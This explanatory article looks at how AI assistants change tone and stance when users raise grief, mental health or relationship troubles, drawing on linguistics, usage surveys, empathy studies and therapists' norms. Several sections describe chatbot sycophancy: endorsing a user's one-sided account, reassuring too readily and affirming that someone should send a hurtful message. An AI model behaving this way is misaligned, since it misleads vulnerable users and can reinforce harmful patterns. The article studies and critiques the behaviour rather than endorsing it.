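# How AI Models Change Their Tone in Conversations About Mental Health, Grief and Relationships

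## What does it mean for an AI model to change register?

Linguists call a variety of language that suits a particular situation a register, and a move from one variety to another a register shift. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, change register with the subject. When a conversation turns to distress, bereavement or a troubled relationship, their replies tend to become warmer and say more about the user's feelings. Sometimes they also side more readily with the user.

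Two invented replies show the shift clearly. Someone asks an assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and it answers, "The #N/A error means VLOOKUP can't find the lookup value in the first column of your range. Check for trailing spaces, or wrap the lookup value in TRIM. If the table isn't sorted, set the last argument to FALSE." When someone else writes "my father died last week", the same assistant answers, "I'm so sorry. Losing your father is enormous, and a week is no time at all. You may feel numb, or angry, or nothing much yet, and any of that would make sense. You don't have to work anything out tonight. Would you like to tell me about him?"

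Sentence length is the easiest difference to see. The spreadsheet reply keeps to sentences of 11 to 17 words, while the condolence opens with a three-word sentence and then varies. Only the condolence uses "I" and "me" or expresses a feeling, and it addresses the user far more often. The spreadsheet reply is certain about the error, but the condolence hedges about the user's state of mind ("may feel", "would make sense"). The spreadsheet reply gives three instructions, whereas the condolence tells the user it is fine to do nothing and ends with a question. Real replies are messier, and researchers have measured how much each of these features changes.

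### Two ways of defining register

The linguist Michael Halliday described the situation behind any piece of language in terms of field, tenor and mode. Field is the subject and the activity. Tenor is who is taking part and how they relate to one another. Mode is the role language plays, including whether it is spoken or typed and whether it is a monologue or an exchange. In the pair above, the mode stays the same, since both are typed chat. The field changes from software to a death. The tenor changes too, even though the bereaved user has said nothing about what sort of relationship they want. They stated a fact in five words, and the model responded to them as someone to comfort. Much of the later argument about AI and emotional support concerns this change in relationship when the topic changes.

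In Douglas Biber's approach, a researcher counts many grammatical and lexical features in each text of a large collection and finds statistically which features rise and fall together. Each cluster becomes a dimension, which the researcher interprets by asking what purpose those features serve in the texts where they are frequent. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a Czech version of the method that reduced 121 features to eight dimensions. One dimension runs from factual to attitudinal writing, and another measures how strongly a text addresses its reader. The condolence would presumably score higher than the spreadsheet answer on both.

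Milička and colleagues adopt a definition of register as "recurring variation in language use" that depends on function and social situation. By this definition, a model has changed register when a whole set of features shifts together, and does so again whenever the same sort of situation comes up, so one kind sentence in one reply doesn't qualify. Halliday's headings help explain why a shift might occur in a given conversation, and Biber's counting method can be used to check whether it did.

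### What the reply does with the user's story

Two replies can be equally gentle and use "you" equally often, while one tells a user that her husband is in the wrong and the other suggests she ask him what happened. The word "rhetorical" covers emotional appeals and the stance a reply takes towards the user's account, both of which register leaves out.

An emotional appeal is wording that works on the reader's feelings to comfort, persuade or keep them engaged. One message can have several of these aims. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published with an update to the model, includes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The line "you deserve connection with others too" encourages the user to go back to their friends. The reply then ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking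 to people. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, objected that this ending invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. The objection seems fair, and it shows that a reader cannot tell whether an appeal is good or bad from its warmth alone.

Describing stance requires more precise terms. Suppose a woman writes that her brother left their father's funeral after twenty minutes and plainly never loved him, and that she has drafted a message cutting her brother out of her life. She asks whether sending it is right. The table gives five possible replies.

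| Term | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Tells her that her feeling is understandable, without judging whether her account is right | "It makes sense that his leaving hurt you." |
| Endorsement | Agrees with her account of what happened, why it happened or who is to blame | "He left because he never loved your father." |
| Reassurance | Tells her that a feared outcome is unlikely, or that things will be all right | "This won't split the family for good." |
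| Reframing | Offers another way to interpret the situation | "Some people leave a funeral early because they can't bear to stay." |
| Sycophancy | Tells her what she wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or frankness | "Yes, send it. It's brave and completely fair." |

Validation and endorsement are the pair most easily confused, partly because a reply can endorse a belief while seeming only to validate a feeling. "Of course you're angry after he abandoned you both" sounds like a remark about anger, but by saying "abandoned", the model also takes a position on what the brother did. A careful reply can validate the feeling without endorsing the belief, even when the belief is plainly false. In another of OpenAI's samples, a user describes aircraft that steal and insert thoughts. The model acknowledges that the user is frightened and under stress, says outright that no aircraft can do this,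 and then reframes the experience as something stress can produce.

Endorsement is sometimes correct. If the brother had written to say he felt nothing for their father, agreeing with the sister would be accurate. Sycophancy differs from the other four terms because it describes a failure rather than a kind of sentence. To call a reply sycophantic, one has to know or estimate what an accurate and frank reply would have been. In the example, the assistant has heard only one side of about twenty minutes of one day, so it has no basis for saying "completely fair".

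Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) treats sycophancy as agreeing excessively with a person's perspective instead of challenging it. One example is a model agreeing, based on a one-sided account, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit, and speak frankly.

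Outside linguistics and psychology, people use these terms more loosely than the table does. Anthropic also describes sycophancy as "excessive validation or praise", where "validation" includes what the table calls endorsement. News coverage uses the word in a similar way. In Goichman-Magril (2026), *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, a clinical psychologist warns that chatbots can validate users too readily and that repeated reassurance may reinforce unhealthy patterns. Such reassurance can do harm even when it is true.

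### How a chat model is made

A chat model acquires its manner in several stages, starting with pretraining. Developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous quantity of human writing. To predict what follows "my father died last week", a model has to capture how people tend to respond to such news in letters, on forums and in fiction. It can therefore produce condolences before anyone trains it to be kind, and it can also produce sarcasm, sermons and indifference, because people write those too. At this stage the model continues text of any sort and has no settled character.

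Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate example replies, and they also use ratings and written principles. For mental health conversations, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models.

In preference training, a part of post-training, the model produces two or more replies to the same message, a human rater or another model judges which is better, and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic describes a recent case in which its researchers built artificial scenarios where people seek advice about relationships, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed its constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. If graders tend to prefer warm replies, this kind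 of training can make a model warmer even if nobody writes a rule saying "be warm". Graders do not always agree about what is good. OpenAI reports that its clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77% of the time.

The last influence on a model's register comes after training, from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running a product places before the user's first message. It can give the model a persona, or character, such as a brisk coding helper or an affectionate companion. It changes only the text the model is continuing, not the model's internal numbers. Milička and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the openings of many kinds of Czech texts, with a system prompt asking it to continue each in the same manner and style. They then asked 254 native speakers to tell the results from human writing. The participants began with mistaken ideas about the machine's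 style, including an expectation that it would be rigid.

The user's messages can also change the model's register, because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the system prompt. If someone mentions a divorce while asking for help with a budget, that sentence remains part of the input for every later reply about the budget. The register can therefore shift halfway through a conversation without any change to the model itself.

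### How many people have these conversations

Surveys in 2026 put the share of people who use AI for emotional support anywhere from a tenth to almost half, depending mostly on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts use for companionship at 4%, compared with 42% for finding information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that the share using chatbots for emotional support falls from 20% among adults under 30 to 2% among those 65 and over.

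The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had got information or advice about mental health from AI in the past year. Its question was broader, so the figure includes people who looked up the symptoms of depression. Only 9% of adults said they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Of those who had used it this way, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional.

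The numbers are higher among younger people. Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School found that almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI for mental health problems, up from one in eight a year earlier (interviewed in Powell, 2026, *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*). Most of these users had not told a parent or doctor.

All of these percentages include people who never use a chatbot. About half of US adults don't, so Pew's one in ten is roughly one in five chatbot users. A study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, which Gawel (2026) covered in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, looked only at users. The abstract of the preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% of 584 adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress.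 Distress was the main predictor of this use. People who tend to keep others at an emotional distance were less likely to seek this support, even after adjusting for distress. The sample was Israeli and the threshold was having sought support at least once, according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew article *In an Israeli survey, 47% of AI users who reported severe distress turned to it for support*, so the 47% is not limited to regular use. The association also doesn't establish whether distress leads to use or use leads to distress.

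Company records count conversations instead of people, which makes these topics look less common than they do in surveys. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Relationships made up 12% of that group, which is well under 1% of the whole sample. This is compatible with the survey figures, since a survey fully counts a person who asks about a marriage once, even if nearly all of that person's conversations are about work. Anthropic's category also excludes people who want to talk without asking what they should do.

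The most widely quoted numbers concern severe cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer applied these rates to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week and got about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively. OpenAI notes that the groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

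Small detection errors can badly distort estimates of something this rare, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 100 out of a million users are truly in a psychotic or manic state. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags just 0.06% of everyone else will flag about 690 people, or 0.07% of users, which is roughly seven times the true rate. A detector that made no false alarms but missed half the real cases would give an estimate of half the true rate. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detection, so an outsider cannot tell whether its estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

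Based on these estimates, even a very rare kind of conversation probably happens many thousands of times a week at this scale. The estimates are not diagnoses, and they cannot show whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or eased anyone's condition, because they include no comparison with similar people who did not use it. They also don't cover the far more typical user who is grieving or furious with a brother but shows none of the three signs.

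## How does a model's language change when the topic turns emotional?

When someone tells a current model about an everyday upset, the reply almost always validates them and usually offers a way to cope. Only about a third of replies ask a question or invite the person to reflect. These findings come from *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (Notsu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which classified three models' replies to 54 messages sent in June 2026.

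### What the replies contain

The messages ranged from raw venting to requests for comfort or perspective to practical requests with some emotional background. Language models wrote sixty messages, and researchers with clinical experience discarded six as too polished or unnatural. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every remaining message once, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, producing 162 replies. Two clinically trained coders, who didn't know which model wrote each reply, split the replies into segments by function and grouped the functions into eight categories.

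| What the reply contains | Share of the 162 replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and validation | 89.5% |
| Suggestions aimed at the feeling, such as a way to calm down or to see things differently | 84.6% |
| An interpretation of why the user feels this way | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions, such as a draft email | 49.4% |
| Questions, or prompts to reflect | 35.2% |
| Other remarks, such as "you got this" | 33.3% |
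| A name for an emotion the user hadn't mentioned | 32.1% |
| Safety advice or crisis resources | 3.1% |

The top row includes reassurance and encouragement as well as validation. The coders had no separate category for endorsement, so the 89.5% doesn't show how often a model took the user's side. However, Notsu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models commonly accepted the poster's account as fact when answering posts that vented about a conflict. The low figure for safety content means little, because suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis and mania were deliberately left out of the messages.

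Claude more often asked about feelings, while Gemini more often named them. About two-thirds of Claude's replies contained a question or a prompt to reflect, against fewer than one in ten of Gemini's. Claude and GPT-5.5 introduced an emotion word that the user hadn't used in about 20% of replies. The overall figure was 32.1%, which implies a little over half for Gemini. If a user wrote that her friends had gone away for the weekend without telling her, Gemini might reply, "You're feeling betrayed and humiliated", while Claude might ask, "What was it like to find out?" Naming the emotion could help someone who struggles to describe it, but the label could be wrong and the user might adopt it anyway. This is one reason therapists tend to help clients find their own words.

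The same three models wrote the messages and answered them, so some of the regularity may come from models responding to model prose. The coders settled their differences by discussion and didn't calculate a measure of agreement. The main results also pool all five registers, so they don't show whether a raw vent draws more validation than a practical request, though the messages would allow that comparison.

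### A template for empathy

The order of these moves is regular too. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) defined ten "tactics" that a reader can identify in a text and gave each a letter. They wrote each reply as a string of letters, merging consecutive repeats of a tactic into one, and searched the strings for common patterns using regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

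The shortest version of the pattern they found, starting from the first word of the reply, is `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "one or none". The middle column of the table explains each part of the pattern, and the right-hand column contains an invented reply to a user who writes that her boyfriend moved out on Sunday and she can't sleep.

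| Part | What it allows | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| `X?` | At most one emotional expression (X), in which the writer voices a reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| `[PV]+` | Paraphrasing (P) and validation (V), in any order and any number of times | "He moved out on Sunday and you've hardly slept since. Of course your mind won't switch off." |
| `[XE]?` | At most one further emotional expression or piece of empowerment (E), meaning praise for the user's character or abilities | "You're handling this better than you think." |
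| `[AIP]+` | Advice (A), information (I) and more paraphrasing, in any order and any number of times | "Try getting up at the same time every day, even after a bad night. A regular wake time helps to reset the body clock." |

This reply is coded as XPVEAI, and the pattern covers all six letters. If the model adds "One relationship ending doesn't mean you'll always be alone", the string gains an R for reappraisal, a tactic that includes both reframing and general optimism. The short pattern has no place for R at that point, so it covers only six of the seven letters. Longer versions of the template handle this by adding a group `[VXER]+`, then another `[AIP]+`, and so on.

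A friend might instead write, "That's awful. When Tom left me I slept on my sister's sofa for a month. Do you want to come over?" This reply doesn't match the pattern, because a P or a V must follow the opening X and the friend's second move is self-disclosure.

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, three models and 27 people with psychology degrees or similar training answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and human annotators marked the tactics in the replies. The second used 1,000 posts and newer models, and a language model marked the tactics. For the human reply to each post, the researchers took the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. The second set of replies is a fairer test of the template because the researchers built the template on the first set.

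| Writer | Replies that match the short template | Replies that match the longest template | Share of a matching reply that the longest template covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (first study) | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (first study) | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (first study) | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| People with psychology training (first study) | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
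| GPT-4o (second study) | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (second study) | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 (second study) | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters (second study) | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |

In the column for the longest template, a reply also counts if a shorter version accounts for the whole of it.

The instructions probably explain some of the gap. In the first study, the models had to act as a peer supporter and write "an appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. The psychology graduates had to write as a close friend, at any length, and the Reddit commenters had no instructions. Self-disclosure explains more of the gap. It appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments and in none of the models' replies in the first study, and a comment that opens with the writer's own story can't fit the template. A reply can also match the short pattern without giving any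 advice, by validating and then paraphrasing, because P belongs to both compulsory groups. But this applies equally to replies written by people, so it can't explain a difference between 12% and 88%.

The psychology graduates' replies matched the short template five times as often as the Reddit commenters' did. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the graduates may have used AI to write their replies. But the template also quite likely resembles what a person with some training writes when asked for their best empathic reply to a stranger's post. Models seem to write that kind of reply nearly every time, while people do so only sometimes.

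In the first study, no model asked questions in more than 11% of its replies, while Notsu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two-thirds. The two teams defined questioning differently and used different prompts, so the difference isn't clear evidence of a trend, but it suggests that models don't all follow the same template. Advice also varied, appearing in at least 89% of each model's replies in the first study but in only about 55% of GPT-4o's and Llama 3.3's in the second.

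### Beside human replies to the same posts

Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) measured wording and grammar on a much larger scale in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies from 55 mental health forums on Reddit, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same posts. Llama and Mistral models gave very similar results.

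GPT-4 Turbo's replies were both warmer and more formal than the human ones. Separate automatic classifiers scored them 19% higher on empathy and 30% higher on formality. These gaps were 0.63 and 0.97 standard deviations respectively (a measure called Cohen's *d*), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Readers would need about eleven years of schooling to understand the model's replies, compared with seven for the human ones. The model used words for sadness 74% more often and words for anger 90% less often, and it almost never swore.

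GPT-4 Turbo used "I", "me" and "my" 70% less often than the Reddit users, and "you" 39% more often. A model's condolence, such as "I'm so sorry", may well contain more first-person words than its answer about a spreadsheet but far fewer than a human reply, because people on these forums talk about their own illnesses, medication and families. When a poster asked about experiences with the antidepressant Lexapro, one commenter said it hadn't worked and another said it had stopped their hot flushes. The model listed benefits and side effects without taking a side. Commenters also asked follow-up questions, which Saha and colleagues found largely missing from the model's replies.

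The biggest measured difference was that the model's replies varied less than the human replies. With each reply represented as a point in a space of meanings, the model's replies lay 57% closer to their common centre than the human replies did, a gap of 1.21 standard deviations. This fits the template, which was found using a completely different method.

### Does the language change with the topic?

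None of these three studies includes an unemotional request for comparison, so they describe emotional replies but don't measure how much those differ from the same model's reply to a practical question. Saha and colleagues used only mental health forums. Gueorguieva and colleagues included posts about work and travel as well as relationships and mental health, but every poster wanted support, and the researchers prompted the models to be empathic.

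*AI in Mental Health* (Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers on three topics, though all were within mental health. In early 2025, the researchers asked eight models the same twenty questions about depression, anxiety and stress, repeating each question on behalf of six kinds of user, such as an older person or a student. Software trained on social media posts then scored each of the 2,880 answers for various emotions, from 0 to 1.

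| Emotion in the answer | Depression | Anxiety | Stress | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.324 | 0.974 | 0.604 | 0.567 to 0.665 |
| Sadness | 0.686 | 0.195 | 0.387 | 0.401 to 0.493 |
| Optimism | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.755 | 0.592 to 0.716 |

The condition mattered much more than the choice of model. Fear varied by 0.65 between conditions and by about 0.1 between models, and the type of user mattered even less. Still, Llama's answers were the most optimistic and joyful, Copilot's were the least optimistic, and Mixtral's were the saddest.

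Much of this difference may come from the subject matter rather than tone. The questions were requests for information, such as whether the user needs tests or how long the symptoms will last. An answer about anxiety has to mention worry, panic and dread, and software trained on tweets will probably classify those words as fear even if the answer is calm. The neutral sentiment scores support this reading, since they stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for all three conditions while fear tripled. The study shows that an answer's emotional vocabulary varies with the condition, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model's manner towards the user changes.

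People who write about a divorce often sound upset, so it can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to the topic or the tone. One way to separate them is to keep the request the same and change only how upset the user sounds. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It (2026)* tested this with instruction-following tasks, using frustrated wording in some versions and a frustrated voice in others. The researchers counted the words in each reply and looked for conciliatory phrases such as "sorry", "I understand" and "take a breath". No model changed its style detectably. This suggests that an irritated tone isn't enough to make a model use comforting language when the task is practical, though tasks with strict instructions leave little room for sympathy.

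*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not (2025)* has a design better suited to this question. It uses 52 questions, each in a neutral, a warm and a frustrated version, on everyday subjects as well as sensitive ones such as justice and health. A direct test of register shift would give one model the same practical request with and without a personal disclosure, such as a sentence about a bereavement, and then count the pronouns, hedges, questions and validating phrases in the two replies.

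### How well models vary register at all

Linguists have used Biber's feature-counting method to test models across a wider range of situations. His original analysis of English has six dimensions, and the main one runs from "involved" to "informational". People use involved language when they are interacting. It has short words and many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe" and "assume".

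Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of various human texts, had them continue in the same style, and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. This comparison accounts for the fact that human authors also become more informational in the second part of a text, by about 1.5 points. Most models were still more informational than the originals. They also moved towards explicit reference, which means spelling out people, times and places that a reader could otherwise infer from the situation. However, a few combinations of model, prompt and settings imitated the originals very closely.

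Continuing a text is fairly easy, because the model already has 500 words in the right style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They told seven open models who was involved in a situation and what the subject was, and left each model to work out the style. The situations covered five registers, which were spoken conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. For each register, they counted Biber's 67 features and calculated a distance between the model's texts and the human texts, which is zero only if the features have the same distribution in both. They also measured the distance between pairs of random samples of human texts to see how much variation to expect by chance.

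Every model differed from the human texts by more than chance would explain, in every register. Spoken conversation was among the hardest registers to match, with distances many times the human baseline, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real speech. Larger models were not always closer to human texts, since the fairly small Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news. Giving the models up to three human examples helped only a little. In nearly all cases, the models also used longer words and more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) than the human texts did. For example, "your experience of isolation" is a nominalised way to write "you feel alone".

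Neither team tested emotional support, and typed chat is probably less involved than speech even between friends. Still, their results are consistent with the formality that Saha and colleagues found on the mental health forums. A model can sound sympathetic and talk about the user's feelings while its grammar stays close to that of careful prose. This mismatch may partly explain why a kind reply can seem artificial, although the researchers did not ask readers about it.

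### Why readers rate the replies as more empathic

Readers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a reply usually rate the AI's as more empathic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the two in healthcare, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher. Both exceptions concerned dermatology. The pooled advantage for ChatGPT was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. At that size, a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a human one about 73% of the time. The advantage varied greatly between studies, and the pooled figure covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

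Gueorguieva and colleagues think the template is part of the reason the models' replies were rated higher. In their first study, 500 people rated replies without knowing who wrote them, and the models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, against 3.71 for the psychology graduates. Paraphrasing shows that the writer has taken in the story, and validation shows that they take the feeling seriously. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared ratings by writer, not by whether a reply matched the template, so their analysis can't establish that the template caused the higher ratings.

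Another explanation is that the AI's replies seem to have taken more effort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them in each situation. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time in the first three experiments. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher and thought the AI had put in more effort. The more effort they saw in a reply from either source, the more empathic they found it.

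The AI's advantage depends a lot on the quality of the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI scored 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a later experiment, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders, and the difference fell to about 0.2. The situations also differed, so the selection may not explain all of the change. But much of the AI's advantage seems to be over people who aren't especially good at writing these replies or aren't trying very hard.

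#### The effect of the label

Readers tend to rate a reply lower when told that a machine wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labelled as AI. Advice labelled as joint human and AI work scored no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. The label doesn't change the wording, so the lower ratings must come from what readers believe about the author. Many people think empathy partly involves feeling something, and they doubt that software feels anything. A caring sentence is also weaker evidence that anyone cares if it takes its author no effort.

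Studies disagree about whether the penalty cancels the advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by the AI and by a human when both were accurately labelled. Wenger and colleagues also labelled every reply accurately, and the AI stayed ahead, but their participants had chosen the source themselves, so those who read an AI reply had wanted one. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems (2026)* found that readers preferred AI-written relationship advice whatever the label said. But 31% of participants failed a recall check, and the label can't have had much effect on people who hardly noticed it. On balance, the penalty looks real and fairly modest, though in some settings it is large enough to cancel the AI's lead.

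#### Length and one-off replies

Critics offer a simpler explanation for the ratings, that the AI writes more. The best-known comparison, from 2023, used 195 patient questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer for free. Health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. Quartz points out that the doctors wrote a median of 52 words and the chatbot 211. Doctors who volunteer answers between patients have little time to express sympathy. In another study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than those of plastic surgery staff, while its brief answers did not differ significantly from the staff's. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that longer replies received higher compassion ratings.

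Length can't fully explain the models' higher empathy ratings. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, readers rated Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as more empathic than the psychology graduates, even though the models averaged 147 and 166 words and the graduates averaged 234. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its 150-word limit and wrote as much as the graduates, but it scored no higher than the other two models. Length probably helps a good deal when a response is compared with a hurried two-sentence answer, and much less when both writers have room to respond to the person.

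A harder problem is that most of the studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues judged single exchanges, and in all of them the raters were observers instead of the people who had asked for help. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening, unlike a rater who reads one reply, keeps seeing the same sequence of paraphrase, validation and advice. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable with repetition.

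*SENSE-7 (2025)* partly fills this gap with 695 conversations, averaging ten turns, which the participants themselves rated. The length of the AI's replies had no significant effect on how empathic people found them, either turn by turn or over the whole conversation. However, the replies averaged nearly 1,400 characters, so the result is weak evidence about very short ones, and the study had no human partner for comparison. A single bad turn mattered much more than length, as conversations with even one turn marked "poor" received overall empathy ratings more than a standard deviation lower than the rest.

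## How do models' replies compare with the way clinicians are taught to talk?

Therapists who compare chatbots' replies with their own tend to find them sympathetic but too quick to give advice. Ordinary readers rate the same kind of reply highly, so the two groups seem to judge by partly different standards. Clinicians learn theirs in training, and several schools of therapy have described what a good reply does.

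### What clinicians learn to do

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, described empathy as sensing another person's private world as if it were one's own, without losing the "as if". *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue et al., 2025) summarises his idea as a double task in which the therapist has to understand the client and communicate that understanding. In practice, a Rogerian reply is a guess that the client can correct. Rogers mostly avoided advice and diagnosis because he thought people could find their own direction once someone understood and accepted them. The wording of this style is easy to copy. In the 1960s, a program called ELIZA did so by turning users' statements into questions without understanding them.

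Marsha Linehan, who created dialectical behaviour therapy for people with intense and unstable emotions, divided validation into six levels. The first three are paying attention, accurately reflecting what the client said, and putting into words what the client left unsaid. At level four, the therapist explains the client's reaction by their history or biology, and at level five by their present circumstances. Level six, "radical genuineness", means treating the client as an equal who can take an honest response.

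The difference between levels four and five matters most here. A man whose first wife left without warning may panic when traffic makes his partner half an hour late. His panic is understandable given his history but not justified by the delay, and saying "anyone would panic" blurs that distinction. Linehan also paired validation with pressure to change. Napiwotzki and colleagues give "I would have felt the same" as an example of radical genuineness, but that claim would be doubtful coming from a model.

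Motivational interviewing, developed by William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, is for people who are undecided about changing something, such as their drinking. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists its core skills as open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. A reflection is a statement that restates or extends what the person said. The method's coding manual treats two reflections per question as good practice, since a run of questions can feel like an interrogation. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to fix someone's problem the "righting reflex", and they warn that arguing for change prompts an undecided person to argue against it. The therapist therefore asks permission before giving advice and afterwards asks what the person thinks of it.

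Suppose someone writes, "My girlfriend took four hours to answer a text on Saturday, so I sent her nine more. I know I'm pushing her away. She's going to leave me, isn't she?" These invented replies follow or break each norm.

| Norm | A good reply | A poor reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (Rogers) | "Those four hours were frightening, and now you're afraid the texts did the damage." | "I know exactly how you feel. Waiting for a reply is the worst!" |
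| Validation (Linehan) | "Silence from someone you love can be scary, so of course you wanted an answer. Nine texts may have made Saturday harder for both of you." | "Anyone would have sent nine texts. She should have replied." |
| Restraint in advice (Miller and Rollnick) | "You want to know she's still there, and you don't want to crowd her. What would you like to do the next time she goes quiet?" | "Mute the chat, go for a run and agree a texting schedule with her." |
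| Limits on reassurance | "I can't know what she'll do, and a guess from me probably wouldn't settle it for long. What would it be like to leave the question open tonight?" | "No, she clearly loves you. She isn't going anywhere." |

In the poor motivational reply, the writer gives reasonable tips without first finding out whether the user has already tried them or whether his girlfriend was simply at work.

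### Why therapists ration reassurance

The poor reply about reassurance might be true, but therapists worry about what happens after it. An answer lowers anxiety within minutes, and that relief teaches the person to ask again at the next doubt. The doubt comes back because nobody can be certain about the future. The person also loses a chance to discover that the anxiety would have faded without an answer, or that not knowing was bearable.

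In obsessive-compulsive disorder, asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, like washing or checking. Someone may ask a partner every night whether the door is locked, or whether a bump they felt while driving could have been a pedestrian. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment, the patient faces the trigger without performing the ritual. Therapists often also coach relatives to stop answering these questions, kindly and by prior agreement.

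A person who asks for the first time whether a medicine is safe with alcohol should still get a straight answer. The warning sign is when someone who already has the answer asks again because the feeling has returned. Friends and partners eventually get fed up, which sets a rough limit on the asking. Goichman-Magril lists among a chatbot's attractions that it never tires or loses patience, but for someone caught in this loop, that removes one of the few limits.

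### Therapists and chatbots answering the same messages

The most direct comparison comes from Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. They had 17 licensed therapists type replies to two scripted users and gave seven chatbots the same messages in May 2024. One user was caught between a girlfriend and family, and the other described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. Two raters coded what each reply did, and the table gives the average count across both conversations.

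| What the replies did | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a concrete suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Pointed out something positive in what the user said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Named the user's emotion | 1.4 | 1.4 |

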